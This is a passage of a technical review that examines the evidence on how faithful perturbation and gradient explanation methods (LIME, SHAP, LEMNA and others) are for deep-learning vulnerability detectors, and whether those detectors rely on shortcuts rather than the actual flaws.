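The meaning of the RMSE figures depends on how LEMNA got one prediction from six regression lines. Guo and colleagues say only that they generate a regression model for each test input, "which can produce an estimated prediction probability". The appendix explains the fitting but not the prediction. The description of their public code, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, doesn't settle the question either, because it describes LEMNA as a mixture regression model with fused lasso in one place and as "Fused LASSO regression", which would be a single line, in another.

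If LEMNA's prediction was the mixture's average, or came from a single fused lasso regression, its surrogate was as linear as LIME's. Its lower error must then come from something other than non-linearity, such as the penalty or how each method weights its perturbed copies.

The companion paper makes it more likely that the prediction came from the best-fitting line, since it identifies one best line for each sample. If it did, part of the improvement comes from having six attempts. If a line's error at x were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3, its RMSE would be 0.17, about the same as LIME's, and the closest of six independent lines would have an RMSE of about 0.06. LEMNA's RMSEs for function starts are lower still, at 0.010 to 0.020, so having six attempts wouldn't explain all of the difference.

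In either case, the error is measured only at the explained inputs. Kernel SHAP's constraint forces its error at those inputs to zero, so a correctly constrained run would beat LEMNA on this measure. Yet Guo and colleagues say that SHAP performed worse than LIME on their classifiers.

A surrogate that misses the explained probability by 0.18 is arguably a poor basis for an explanation, and the label test results agree with the RMSE. I find the label tests better evidence because they show that LEMNA's ranking was more useful than LIME's on these five classifiers.

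They do not show that the mixture was responsible. The obvious control is LEMNA with a single line (K = 1), but it is not among the four settings in the published sensitivity test. Reducing K from six to four raised the RMSE at O0 only from 0.0102 to 0.0105, so four lines may already be enough, or the number of lines may hardly matter.

That control is also useful because the model has many parameters. Each line has one coefficient per feature, a variance and a mixing weight, so six lines over 200 bytes have 1,212 parameters, which LEMNA estimates from 500 copies. Fused lasso reduces the effective number of parameters for the byte sequences. For the PDF classifier, Guo and colleagues set S to 10,000, which in effect switches the penalty off and leaves 822 parameters to estimate from 500 copies.

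### What the output and the penalty leave out

However LEMNA fits its surrogate, the analyst receives one list of features ranked by the coefficients of a single line. The list cannot represent "A or B" or "A only with B". Guo, Huang and colleagues assume that a single line is enough near the input, and they acknowledge that this fails in some cases. Their remedy is to combine the coefficients of several lines, but this produces another linear ranking. Still, most analysts want a short ranked list, and a well-chosen line may rank the features better than a badly fitted one.

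Fused lasso doesn't represent interactions either. It makes the coefficients of adjacent features similar, as in β₂(x₂ + x₃), but the two features still contribute separately. If calls A and B were adjacent features, equal coefficients of 0.4 would make the penalty on their difference zero for both toy detectors.

The penalty also links tokens by position, but dependent tokens in code are often far apart. A `free(p)` and the later use of `p` may be thirty lines apart. Program slices bring related statements closer together, but the tokens that matter are still rarely side by side. The penalty suits function starts better, because the decisive bytes tend to be adjacent. At O0, 95% of functions begin with the same three bytes, `55 89 e5`.

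Adjacent tokens can even have opposite effects. In `if (n <= 64) memcpy(buf, src, n);`, the check comes just before the call it guards. An ordinary linear fit to the four cases of the "guard" detector gives the call a coefficient of 0.4 and the check −0.4. If the penalty forces these coefficients to be equal, the best value for both is zero, and the explanation shows neither effect.

The defence is that S is adjustable, and Guo and colleagues recommend a larger value for less dependent features. But their value for function starts, 0.0001, is puzzling. S limits the sum of the differences between coefficients, so no two of the 200 coefficients in a line could differ by more than 0.0001. Even for byte values of up to 255, that changes the output by less than 0.03. Such tiny differences might be enough, since a ranking depends only on the order of the coefficients, or the code may apply the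 penalty in another form. Warnecke and colleagues chose a similar value, 0.001, when they re-implemented LEMNA for VulDeePecker, with three lines instead of six.

### Newer surrogates, and a guarantee

Recent work has mostly replaced the linear surrogate with a non-linear one. Shrestha and colleagues use a spline, a function made of straight pieces joined at "knots", and sample perturbed copies of the input directly from its neighbourhood instead of reweighting distant ones. Over five datasets, their RMSE on 50,000 copies around each input was on average 65% lower than LIME's.

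Most of that gain seems to come from the sampling. LEMON, an earlier method that samples the same way but fits an ordinary line, already had an RMSE 47% lower than LIME's. The spline would also help less with tokens, because knots are useful when a feature takes many values, while a token is only on or off and a line already fits two values. Only the spline's product terms, which multiply features together, could capture how tokens combine.

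Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit an ordinary decision tree to the perturbed copies, convert it into a small neural network with softened splits, and adjust all the splits together. They report consistently higher fidelity than with LIME's usual surrogates, again on tabular data. Judging by the toy detectors, trees suit code better than splines, though softened splits matter less when every feature is binary. An ordinary shallow tree would be a sensible first surrogate to try on a vulnerability detector.

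Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, keep the line and prove something about it. Their setting matches token deletion well, because every feature is a switch, coded as +1 or −1. The surrogate w may use at most k features and has to match the model at the explained input, so w·x = f(x). They compare two errors:

- The fidelity error is the surrogate's average squared error, divided by four, on random copies near x.
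- The relevance error looks only at copies to which the surrogate gives the same value as x. It is the average squared difference between the model's output on those copies and its output on x, also divided by four.

If each additional changed feature makes a copy less likely by a factor of e^(−σ), then

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error

The factor is one divided by the probability that a random copy leaves all k features unchanged. Any such copy gets the same value as x. The two errors measure the same difference on every copy with that value, so restricting the average to those copies can raise it by at most this factor. For five features, the factor is 32 when σ = 0 and about 1.3 when σ = 3. At σ = 3, a random copy of a 100-token slice has about five tokens changed.

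In their experiments, LIME systematically failed to match the model at the explained input. Its fidelity error was sometimes lower than that of their methods, because it was not required to match the model at that input, but its relevance error was higher.

The guarantee is useful because it uses a measurable error to limit one that is hard to compute. It doesn't ensure that the fidelity error is small, and for a detector with strong interactions that error may not be small. The guarantee also doesn't identify the interaction. With "vulnerable" coded as +1 and "not vulnerable" as −1, the "either" and "both" detectors have the same best two-feature explanation for every value of σ. It gives each call a weight of 0.5, and the relevance error is zero in both cases.

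## Do independent comparisons confirm the claims of high fidelity?

LEMNA was more faithful than LIME in tests by LEMNA's developers, and the search for token combinations was more faithful than LEMNA in tests by its own developers. In both cases, the developers also chose the data, the tests and the settings of the rival methods. Warnecke and colleagues, who had no competing method of their own, compared six existing methods on four security systems, including VulDeePecker. LEMNA did worse than LIME on all four. The combination search was published a year after that comparison and still seems to lack an independent test on vulnerability detectors.

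### Six methods on four detectors

Three of the methods, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, perturb the input and need only the detector's outputs. Plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients need the network's parameters. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a neutral input x′, such as a vector of zeros, to the real input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

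The detectors differ greatly in the size of their inputs:

| Detector | Network | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Feed-forward | Thousands of features of an Android app, such as permissions | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Feed-forward | 135 features of a PDF file | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Convolutional | The bytecode of an Android app, sometimes over 500,000 instructions | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Recurrent | A program slice, cut or padded to 50 tokens | 90.8% |

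Warnecke and colleagues used six criteria. They measured how fast the probability falls as tokens are removed, how many relevance values are close to zero (sparsity), how often a method fails to produce a usable explanation, how closely repeated runs agree, and how long a run takes. They judged the sixth, robustness to attack, from earlier literature. The table gives four of the results for VulDeePecker.

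| Method | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Top-ten overlap between runs | Seconds per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.745 | 0.446 | 0.030 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.839 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.625 | 0.827 | 1 | 0.029 |
| LEMNA | 0.764 | 0.416 | 0.416 | 6.1 |
| Plain gradients | 0.856 | 0.816 | 1 | 0.0008 |
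| SHAP | 0.869 | 0.813 | 0.440 | 5.0 |

An area of 0.571 means the detector kept an average probability of about 57% for its original label over the curve. LIME and integrated gradients are nearly tied, but LEMNA is well behind. The comparison includes no random ranking, so it is unclear whether SHAP's 0.869 is any better than the score from picking tokens at random.

LIME performed this well only on code. On DAMD its area was 0.919, compared with 0.499 for integrated gradients. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that perturbation methods have an advantage on VulDeePecker because they score whole tokens, while white-box methods score each of the 200 numbers that represent a token and add up the scores. The length of the input probably matters too, because 500 perturbed copies are plenty for 50 tokens but far too few for 500,000 instructions. Neither reason explains why SHAP and LEMNA, which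 also perturb whole tokens, did so much worse than LIME.

LEMNA's explanations had low sparsity, meaning that they gave high relevance to many tokens at once. In one Android app, LEMNA marked 2,048 instructions as clearly relevant, while layer-wise relevance propagation marked 14. Warnecke and colleagues attribute this to LEMNA's fused lasso penalty. That is likely, because the setting they used forces the coefficients in a line to be almost equal, so nearly every token can look equally important.

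The run times exclude the time spent creating the perturbed copies and running the detector on them. LIME's 0.030 seconds therefore covers only the regression, and LIME as a whole isn't as fast as layer-wise relevance propagation. LEMNA's regression alone took about 200 times as long as LIME's, so it would take 17 hours for 10,000 slices.

### Running the same explanation twice

Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times on the same inputs. On VulDeePecker, two runs of a perturbation method shared only 42% to 45% of their top ten tokens. This is more than the 20% that two random lists of ten from a full 50-token slice would share on average, but more than half of each list still changed from run to run.

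The detector always gives the same output for the same copy, so measurement noise can't explain why the estimates vary between samples. If the probability were exactly a constant plus a sum of token effects, 51 sufficiently different copies of a 50-token slice would determine the constant and all the effects, and an ordinary regression on 500 copies would return the same list every time. The variation must therefore come from interactions and other non-linearity in the detector, or from the fitting procedure, for example a penalty on the coefficients or LEMNA's initial guess. This gives some support to Warnecke and colleagues' conclusion that the assumption of a simple local boundary fails for some of these detectors, though the experiment doesn't separate non-linearity from the effects of the fitting procedure.

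On DAMD the overlap was 4% or less, even though the comparison there covered the top 50 instructions. This is expected, because 500 copies cannot determine hundreds of thousands of coefficients.

Increasing the number of copies from 500 to 8,000 should cut the random error in each coefficient to about a quarter, but it requires 7,500 more queries. A precaution that takes fewer queries is to run the method several times and show the analyst only the tokens that recur across runs.

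However, repeatability is a weak sign of fidelity. Plain gradients gave identical results in every run but had the second-worst deletion curve on VulDeePecker. Fixing the random seed would make LIME's results identical across runs too, without improving its coefficients.

The instability also affects comparisons between methods. On VulDeePecker, all six methods produced different top tokens. Some of that variation is random, because LIME's output often varies between runs on the same input. But the three white-box methods have no random element, and their top tokens also differed.

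### When almost no copy changes the label

A surrogate can learn only from differences between the outputs for different copies of a snippet. If a snippet contains neither of the risky calls that the "either" detector responds to, the detector outputs 0.1 whichever tokens are deleted. The best-fitting surrogate is then the constant 0.1, which gives every token a weight of zero.

Warnecke and colleagues found this failure in practice. For one benign Android app, SHAP returned only zeros, while plain gradients highlighted the touchscreen feature, the launcher category and the internet permission. Many features make an app look benign and only a few make it look malicious. Switching off those few gets a malicious app classified as benign, but switching off some of a benign app's features usually doesn't change its classification.

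They counted an explanation as incomplete if fewer than 5% of the perturbed copies received the opposite label.

| Detector | Benign or safe inputs that reach 5% | Malicious or vulnerable inputs that reach 5% | Incomplete explanations, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 24.2% | 97.1% | 66.3% |
| DAMD | 5.9% | 94.8% | 44.9% |
| Mimicus+ | 73.5% | 98.9% | 14.2% |
| VulDeePecker | 90.5% | 99.8% | 7.1% |

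VulDeePecker does best by a wide margin. A likely reason is that safe code often contains something whose removal makes it look dangerous, such as the check in `if (n <= 64) memcpy(buf, src, n);`. Some predictions may also flip because the removal damages the code.

The 5% rule is probably too strict for methods that record probabilities, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 is informative even though the label stays the same. An explanation made up of zeros can also be correct, as in the snippet without risky calls, where no token affects the output. The prediction there depends on the absence of such calls, which can be tested by inserting or replacing tokens but not by deleting them.

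Warnecke and colleagues advise against perturbation methods in security unless another source can make up for their incomplete explanations. This particular objection is weak for "vulnerable" predictions about code, the ones analysts mostly need to understand, because 99.8% of the vulnerable slices reached the threshold.

### When only the outputs are available

Averaged over the four detectors, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation performed best, and Warnecke and colleagues recommend them for general use. An outside auditor can't run either method on a remote service. For that case, *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* (Warnecke, 2024) recommends either using LIME or training a copy of the detector on its outputs and applying a white-box method to the copy.

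Warnecke tried the second option on the Android and PDF detectors that use fixed features. The top ten features for the copy and the original overlapped by about 70% on Drebin+ and 55% on Mimicus+. The overlap is encouraging, but it measures whether two explanations agree, not whether the original detector responds to the features chosen from the copy. An auditor could check that with an ordinary deletion test, which needs only the original's outputs.

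A dishonest provider could also deceive the auditor. Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack, devised by Slack and colleagues, that exploits how little perturbed inputs resemble real ones. The provider recognises the perturbed inputs and passes them to a second, harmless model, so LIME and SHAP explain the wrong model. The same attack should work against LEMNA. Warnecke and colleagues consider it difficult because the attacker has to intercept the classification of the perturbed inputs, but a provider that runs its own service can do this easily. Perturbed code is even easier to recognise, since most deletions leave a program that doesn't parse. Type-preserving replacements would be harder to recognise.

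### Three studies, three orders

The three comparisons that bear on LEMNA's standing put the methods in three different orders. The last column describes the VulDeePecker experiment.

| | LEMNA's developers | The search's developers | Independent comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, most faithful first | LEMNA, LIME, SHAP | Search, SHAP, LEMNA | LIME, LEMNA, SHAP |
| Input | Bytes of compiled programs, PDF features | Program slices | Program slices of 50 tokens |
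| Features removed | 5 to 25 of up to 200 bytes | 5 tokens | Up to about 40 tokens |
| What they recorded | Labels | Labels, and agreement with a retrained detector | Probabilities |

Warnecke and colleagues' version of LEMNA also used three lines in its mixture, where the original used six. This is unlikely to explain its poor results. In the original study, going from six lines to four hardly changed the error. Using three lines also halves the number of parameters, which should make them easier to estimate from 500 copies.

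Other differences apply only to code. The independent comparison overwrote tokens with vectors of zeros, whereas the search's developers deleted them, and a recurrent network may react differently to the two. The number of tokens removed could also matter, because removing 40 of 50 tests nearly the whole ranking, while removing only five of them tests just the top, and a method can do well on one test and poorly on the other.

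The PDF detector helps narrow down why the results differ, because LEMNA's developers and Warnecke and colleagues both tested one with the same 135 features. These features have no token positions or embeddings, and both groups effectively switched off the fused lasso penalty and fitted LEMNA to 500 copies. Yet the original study found LIME no better than random selection, while the independent one gave it an area of 0.257 (lower is better), clearly ahead of LEMNA's 0.405 and not far from the best score of 0.206. The most likely cause is how each group implemented and tuned the methods, particularly LIME, which probably had poor settings in the original study if it couldn't beat random selection on 135 features.

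LEMNA may have had the same problem. Warnecke and colleagues reimplemented it from its description, and they present its mixture as a weighted sum of linear functions, which is itself linear. If their code worked that way, they compared two linear methods, and LIME's lead doesn't show whether a non-linear surrogate helps on code.

Studies may disagree about whether SHAP or LEMNA is better on program slices because they tested the methods differently. The search's developers found SHAP better after fine-tuning a second detector without the selected tokens, whereas Warnecke and colleagues found LEMNA better on a fixed detector. Whether each study ranked tokens by signed or absolute weight could matter even more, because separating the signs improved the result by 48.71 points in the search's own ablation.

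One experiment could settle most of this. It would give LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and the search the same number of queries to a single trained detector for program slices, with a random ranking as the baseline. LEMNA would run with one, three and six lines, each with a tight and a loose penalty. Every method would perturb by deletion, by zero vectors and by type-preserving replacement, and the experimenters would test each explanation with all three kinds of removal. They would record the probability after 1, 5, 10 and 40 removals and repeat everything with several random seeds.

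If LEMNA does as well with one linear component as with six, the mixture isn't helping. If loosening the penalty closes the gap to LIME, the penalty setting caused the gap. If the search does better than the other methods only after five deletions, and worse under the other kinds of removal, its advantage comes from optimising for its own test. VulDeePecker is small by current standards, so the experiment wouldn't need much compute.

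### Comparisons since then

A later independent comparison in security supports part of the result. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, tested nine methods on system logs, malware and manipulated images. Methods that work backward through the network, such as integrated gradients, identified relevant inputs better than LIME and SHAP did. None of the three tasks involves source code, the one area where LIME had been competitive.

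The order isn't the same everywhere, though. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) ranked four methods on deep networks that classify network traffic, using a faithfulness score that replaces features with their mean. SHAP came first with 0.63 and LIME last with 0.28, the reverse of their places on VulDeePecker. When the sampling and repair of perturbed copies were adapted to network protocols, LIME fell to −0.07 and integrated gradients dropped from second place to third. Sampling and repair were changed together, so their separate effects are unknown, but how one perturbs the input can evidently change which method looks better.

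The same study shows that LIME's instability depends on the setting. Repeated runs gave identical top features in 6 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. Those six include deep networks, the kind of classifier on which LIME had the lowest average faithfulness.

Rankings can also conflict because they use different metrics, however careful the experiments are. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares comprehensiveness and sufficiency with infidelity, which measures how badly the token scores predict changes in the model's output. It argues that the three can rank explanations differently, so choosing one is not a neutral decision.

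Comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Suppose a detector outputs 0.1 + 0.8a, where a is 1 if call A is present and 0 if it is deleted, and ignores a second token, C. One explanation gives A a score of 8 and C a score of 0, while another gives them 0.39 and 0.41. The first does better on comprehensiveness, because removing its top token lowers the output by 0.8, while removing the second's top token has no effect. The second does better on infidelity, because its average squared error over the two single deletions is 0.17, compared with about 26 for the first, which predicts a drop of 8 where the real one is 0.8. The order of the scores matters to an analyst deciding where to look, and their size matters to one estimating how far the detector's output will fall after a fix.

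The closest recent counterpart to the 2020 study for transformer models of code is *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?* by Roy, Roy and Roy (2026). They compare six established methods and their own, CoScoreX, on four models. CoScoreX scores a token by combining information from similar programs with information from programs of the opposite class. They measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and check statistically whether differences between methods are consistent.

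Roy and colleagues describe CoScoreX's fidelity as "competitive and stable" and say its main strength is finding small sets of tokens that do well on sufficiency. This claim is believable and more modest than the one LEMNA's developers made. However, a meaningless fragment can score well on sufficiency if the model is overconfident, so a good sufficiency score needs support from comprehensiveness. Roy and colleagues name three limitations: the method depends on the quality of the embeddings, the datasets resemble each other, and tests based on masking cover only part of what fidelity means. They also developed one of the seven methods, so the study is independent only for the other six.

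"Stable" seems to mean that the scores are consistent across models and tasks. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 test of run-to-run agreement on a code transformer, and the old settings would probably produce poor agreement. The detectors that Pintore and colleagues examined accept 510 tokens, so a linear surrogate with one weight per token has 511 unknowns, and 500 perturbed copies cannot determine them even if the detector is perfectly additive. Scoring whole lines instead of tokens would reduce the unknowns to a few dozen for most functions.

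## Does a faithful explanation show that the model understands the code?

An explanation can have high fidelity even if the detector it explains has learned nothing about buffer overflows. Suppose a detector outputs 0.9 for any function that contains `memcpy` and 0.1 for any other. It flags the safe line `if (n <= 64) memcpy(buf, src, n);` and would also flag the line without the check. In both cases the explanation "`memcpy`" is perfectly faithful, because deleting that token lowers the output by 0.8 and deleting any other token has no effect. An explanation that highlighted the check would look better to a security expert, but it would be wrong about the detector.

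### Fidelity and the lines that matter

Cheng and colleagues, who found that high fidelity is weak evidence of agreement with the known flaw, tested ten explanation methods on seven detectors. Five of the methods explained four detectors that read programs as graphs. The other five, including LIME and SHAP, explained three that read sequences of tokens, among them VulDeePecker and SySeVR. They used only vulnerable functions that the detectors had correctly flagged. Besides fidelity, they computed a coverage rate:

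coverage = marked lines that the explanation includes / all marked lines

They marked triggering lines, where the flaw takes effect, and fixing lines, which a patch changes. In one of their examples, a function allocates 50 characters for `data`, fills them, and later copies 99 characters from `data` to another array. The copy is the triggering line, and the three lines that allocate and fill `data` are the fixing lines. The patched function contains the same copy, so the triggering line is little help to a detector trained to tell the two versions apart.

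The 7% to 64% coverage of triggering lines reported earlier, despite high fidelity, came from applying GNNExplainer, a method for finding the most important parts of a graph, to a detector called IVDetect. The range is probably wide partly because the explanations varied from one to seven nodes. In a smaller test of the same explainer and detector, coverage rose from 3% with one node to 68% with seven. An explanation with one node can't cover several lines, so the 7% is not as poor a result as it looks.

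The results for LIME on VulDeePecker are better evidence, because Cheng and colleagues also report the results that random and perfect choices of tokens would achieve. The table gives their figures for seven tokens. Fidelity is the average drop in the detector's output, and coverage is the share of the tokens in the fixing lines.

| Choice of tokens | Fidelity, synthetic code | Coverage, synthetic code | Fidelity, real code | Coverage, real code |
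|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.65 | 23% | 0.39 | 3% |
| Random | 0.12 | 18% | 0.01 | 3% |
| Perfect | not applicable | 83% | not applicable | 23% |

On real code, LIME found tokens that strongly affected the detector's output, but it covered no more of the fixing lines than chance would. This may be partly due to the labels, since the marked lines come from patches that sometimes change unrelated code. On the synthetic programs, which have cleaner labels, LIME was only slightly better than chance.

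### A poor explainer or a poor detector?

Low coverage can mean that the explanation missed what the detector used, or that the detector used something other than the flaw. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments to separate these causes.

In the first, they retrained three detectors on pairs of synthetic functions, one vulnerable and one patched, that differed mainly in the fixing lines. If the explanation methods work, they should now highlight those lines more often, and most of them did. For the Reveal detector, the coverage of Grad-CAM, a gradient method, rose from 40% to 68% with seven nodes. For the token-based detector, SHAP's coverage rose from 21% to 34%. This suggests that some of the earlier misses were due to the detectors, but coverage was still far from complete.

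Fidelity fell in both cases, from 0.45 to 0.21 for Grad-CAM and from 0.64 to 0.52 for SHAP. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that fidelity is the wrong measure. But the scores being compared come from different networks, and if a network spreads its evidence over more tokens, its output will change less when it loses seven of them.

The second experiment removed one to three random tokens or graph nodes from each function, 100 times per function, to test how easily irrelevant changes flip a prediction. Depending on the detector, 43% to 90% of the removals that changed the label to "not vulnerable" touched neither a triggering line nor a fixing line.

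That result is hard to interpret without a baseline. The example function has fourteen lines, four of them marked, so removing one to three random lines would miss all the marked ones about half the time. A figure near 50% could mean only that the detector reacts equally to all lines.

Some of the unmarked lines are also relevant. The lines that create and fill the destination array determine how many characters the function copies, and in one version Cheng and colleagues repaired the function by changing those lines. But their measure counts removals from those lines as unrelated to the vulnerability.

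The third experiment tested the detectors on such repairs. For each type of flaw, 100 vulnerable functions that the detectors had flagged were fixed by hand. The training data contained all the tokens used in these fixes, but not the fixes themselves. The detectors recognised 10% to 32% of the repaired functions as safe. Their accuracy on the original patches was higher, with a gap of 55% to 87% depending on the detector.

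This experiment is the most convincing of the three because it doesn't depend on any explanation method. The detectors had learned what the usual patch looks like, but most had not learned what makes the copy safe. One graph-based detector, DeepWuKong, misclassified both a vulnerable function and its fixed version after placeholder names such as VAR1 and VAR2 were renumbered.

Fidelity is a poor measure of whether an explanation locates the flaw in vulnerable code, but it was never meant to measure that. If irrelevant tokens can flip a vulnerability detector's label, a faithful explanation has to include them. The evidence doesn't support Cheng and colleagues' broader conclusion that fidelity is unsuitable for evaluating explanations of these detectors. Their case against existing perturbation-based explainers, which they also consider unsuitable, is weaker than they suggest. They class LIME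 and SHAP as surrogate methods, but both work by perturbing the input, and both covered more of the fixing lines after retraining.

### Removing the bug and keeping the warning

A more direct test is to delete as much code as possible while the detector still outputs "vulnerable", then check whether the bug is still there. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) did this with delta debugging in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*. They accepted a shorter program only if it compiled, kept its "vulnerable" prediction and contained no new bug. Requiring compilation let them check the result with Infer, a conventional program analyser, and ruled out the broken syntax that makes most deletion results hard to interpret.

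They call the resulting measure signal-aware recall:

signal-aware recall = vulnerable programs flagged, with the bug still in the reduced version / all vulnerable programs

Ordinary recall has the same denominator but counts every vulnerable program that the detector flags. The ranges in the table cover a convolutional, a recurrent and a graph network, each tested on the same three datasets.

| Test programs | Recall (%) | Signal-aware recall (%) |
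|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (synthetic buffer overflows) | 95.4 to 99.7 | 58.4 to 62.7 |
| Juliet (synthetic, many flaw types) | 98.6 to 99.9 | 76.0 to 77.0 |
| GitHub projects | 54.9 to 69.8 | 46.2 to 60.8 |

On the synthetic programs, more than a third of the correct warnings remained after the overflow was removed. The three networks succeeded and failed on mostly the same synthetic programs despite their different designs, which suggests that the cause lies in the data. On GitHub code, the detectors' accuracy was only 57% to 60%, so the smaller drop there doesn't mean that they understood more. About 13% of the GitHub programs that they correctly flagged could not be reduced, mostly because the programs did not compile in the test environment, and these cases count in the detector's favor.

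Suneja and colleagues describe signal-aware recall as an upper bound, because a different reduction might have found a bug-free program where theirs did not. It is an upper bound on how often the detector needs the bug to raise a warning, but not on how often the detector responds to the bug. Suppose that, for the "either" detector from earlier, call A is the real flaw and call B is harmless. If the reduction discards A first, only B remains and signal-aware recall counts a failure, although the detector also responds to A. A failure does prove that the detector gives a false alarm on a valid, bug-free part of the same program.

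One of their examples shows that interpreting such a result still takes judgement. The original program copies 11 wide characters into an array of 10. The reduced version no longer contains the copying statement but still declares both arrays, with sizes of 10 and 10+1, and the convolutional network still labels it "vulnerable". The network may have learned that mismatched sizes are dangerous, which is half of the flaw and probably the half that separates vulnerable programs from safe ones in the dataset. The sizes may also have stayed only because the program would not compile without them.

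### Where programmers look

Both of these studies compare a detector's evidence with the location of a known flaw. Tasks such as summarising code have no such location, so researchers have used people as the reference. In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) compared SHAP scores with the eye movements of 27 programmers who read and summarised Java methods. They computed the scores for six models, including GPT-4, StarCoder and Code Llama, on 68 methods and correlated them with how long and how often the programmers looked at each token.

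For any pairing of a model with a measure of gaze, the model's scores had a statistically significant correlation with the programmers' gaze on at most 22% of the methods, compared with about 5% expected by chance. These correlations were often near 0.5 or −0.5, so they did not show a general match. Summaries were no better when a model's scores were closer to the programmers' gaze.

This result is about plausibility. The study didn't test whether deleting the tokens with the highest SHAP scores changed the summaries more than deleting other tokens, so it can't show whether SHAP described the models correctly. A close match would not have shown this either. Li and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be the wrong tool for this task, or that models and people may reason about code differently.

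The scores of any two models did correlate significantly on 85% of the methods. This agreement makes it unlikely that SHAP's output was mostly noise, but it could reflect either a shared way of processing code or a shared side effect of masking tokens.

Gaze is an imperfect reference too. People look longer at code that is hard to read, which isn't always the code that determines the summary. A long identifier also attracts more gaze because it takes up more space, but its length didn't add to its SHAP score, because the study averaged the scores of an identifier's pieces. The study doesn't report how well one programmer's gaze predicts another's, so it's hard to say how much agreement to expect from a model.

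### Two readings of a mismatch

When an explanation highlights tokens that an expert considers irrelevant, either the explanation is wrong about the model or the model relies on a shortcut. One should replace the explanation method in the first case, but keep it and repair the model in the second.

Two edits can help to distinguish a model that understands the flaw from one that relies on particular tokens. One changes the highlighted tokens without changing what the program does, and the other repairs the flaw without changing the highlighted tokens. In the function where a CodeBERT detector focused on a `memcpy` and neglected the unchecked `strcpy`, one could replace the `memcpy` with an equivalent loop, and separately add a length check to the `strcpy`.

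| Output after changing the highlighted tokens | Output after repairing the flaw | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays the same | The model relies on a shortcut, and the explanation found it |
| Stays the same | Changes | The model responds to the flaw, and the explanation missed it |
| Changes | Changes | The model uses both, and the explanation is incomplete |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The evidence is elsewhere, or several cues can replace one another |

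Explanations are most useful to developers in the first row, because developers can't detect a shortcut from test accuracy when the shortcut raises that accuracy. Explanations are riskier for an analyst, who may dismiss a real vulnerability because the explanation looks wrong. The engineers at Facebook treated unreasonable explanations as a sign of a false alarm, but the `strcpy` function really was vulnerable. A warning based on a bad reason is uninformative, but it can still be correct.

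### Do language-model detectors still take shortcuts?

The detectors in the studies by Cheng and Suneja are small networks without the pretraining that current models have. Pintore and colleagues tested fine-tuned transformers, including a detector called LineVul. When they trained and tested LineVul on the same dataset, BigVul, its F1 score was 0.91. When they trained it on a different dataset, Devign, its F1 score on BigVul was 0.11, about what one would get by flagging every function. Yet the overlap between its attention and the vulnerable lines was 0.12 in the first case and 0.13 in the second, so closer attention to the flaw apparently doesn't explain the much higher score.

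These models may be responding to general properties of the code, such as its size. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, trained a classifier on 23 simple counts, such as the number of loops or pointer operations. On PrimeVul, a large benchmark, its F1 score was 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for the best of five fine-tuned language models. Using only the number of local variables, the classifier still reached more than 90% of its original score.

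They then compared earlier and later versions of the same functions to see how well changes in the counts predicted changes in each model's output. The counts explained 42%, 38% and 25% of the variation for three models of about 125 million parameters, but almost none for two models of about 7 billion. Because the larger models were no better at the task, Weissberg and colleagues suspect that they use other simple features. That's a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't test it. Real edits change what the code does as well as its counts, so even the 42% isn't purely an effect of the counts.

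If a detector responds to the number of local variables, a list of important tokens is a bad way to show it. Deleting one variable out of twenty barely changes the count, so each variable gets a small score. An analyst would see a heat map with no clear peaks and could easily blame the explanation method.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, tested larger models for shortcuts without using explanations. They fine-tuned five language models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on vulnerable functions together with either unrelated safe functions or the patched versions. They also trained variants that write out their reasoning before answering. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B flagged each kind of function in a test set of vulnerable functions and their patched versions.

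| Safe functions in training | Written reasoning | Vulnerable flagged (%) | Patched flagged (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | No | 97.0 | 94.4 | 2.6 |
| Unrelated | Yes | 69.4 | 64.6 | 4.8 |
| Patched versions | No | 77.7 | 67.6 | 10.1 |
| Patched versions | Yes | 59.8 | 54.0 | 5.8 |

The model in the first row looked good on an ordinary test with unrelated safe functions, where it flagged 85% of the vulnerable functions and 24% of the safe ones. On patched functions, its false alarm rate was 94.4%, though this figure may be inflated. Both tests draw on the same pool of vulnerable functions, but the model flagged 85% of them in the first and 97% in the second. If the two datasets were split into training and test sets separately, many vulnerable functions in the second test would have been in the training data, and the model may have flagged the patched versions because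 they closely resembled functions it had been trained on.

The third row doesn't have this problem, but it is hardly better, because the model's accuracy there was 58% and always answering "vulnerable" would score about 57%.

Huang and colleagues credit written reasoning with reducing reliance on surface patterns. Edits that don't affect behaviour, such as renaming parameters or adding code that never runs, lowered F1 by 3.9 to 7.2 points without reasoning and generally by about one point or less with it. But the table suggests that for Llama, reasoning mostly made the model flag less code overall. It didn't make the model much better at telling a flaw from its repair, and after training on patched versions, reasoning reduced the difference in how the model treated the two.

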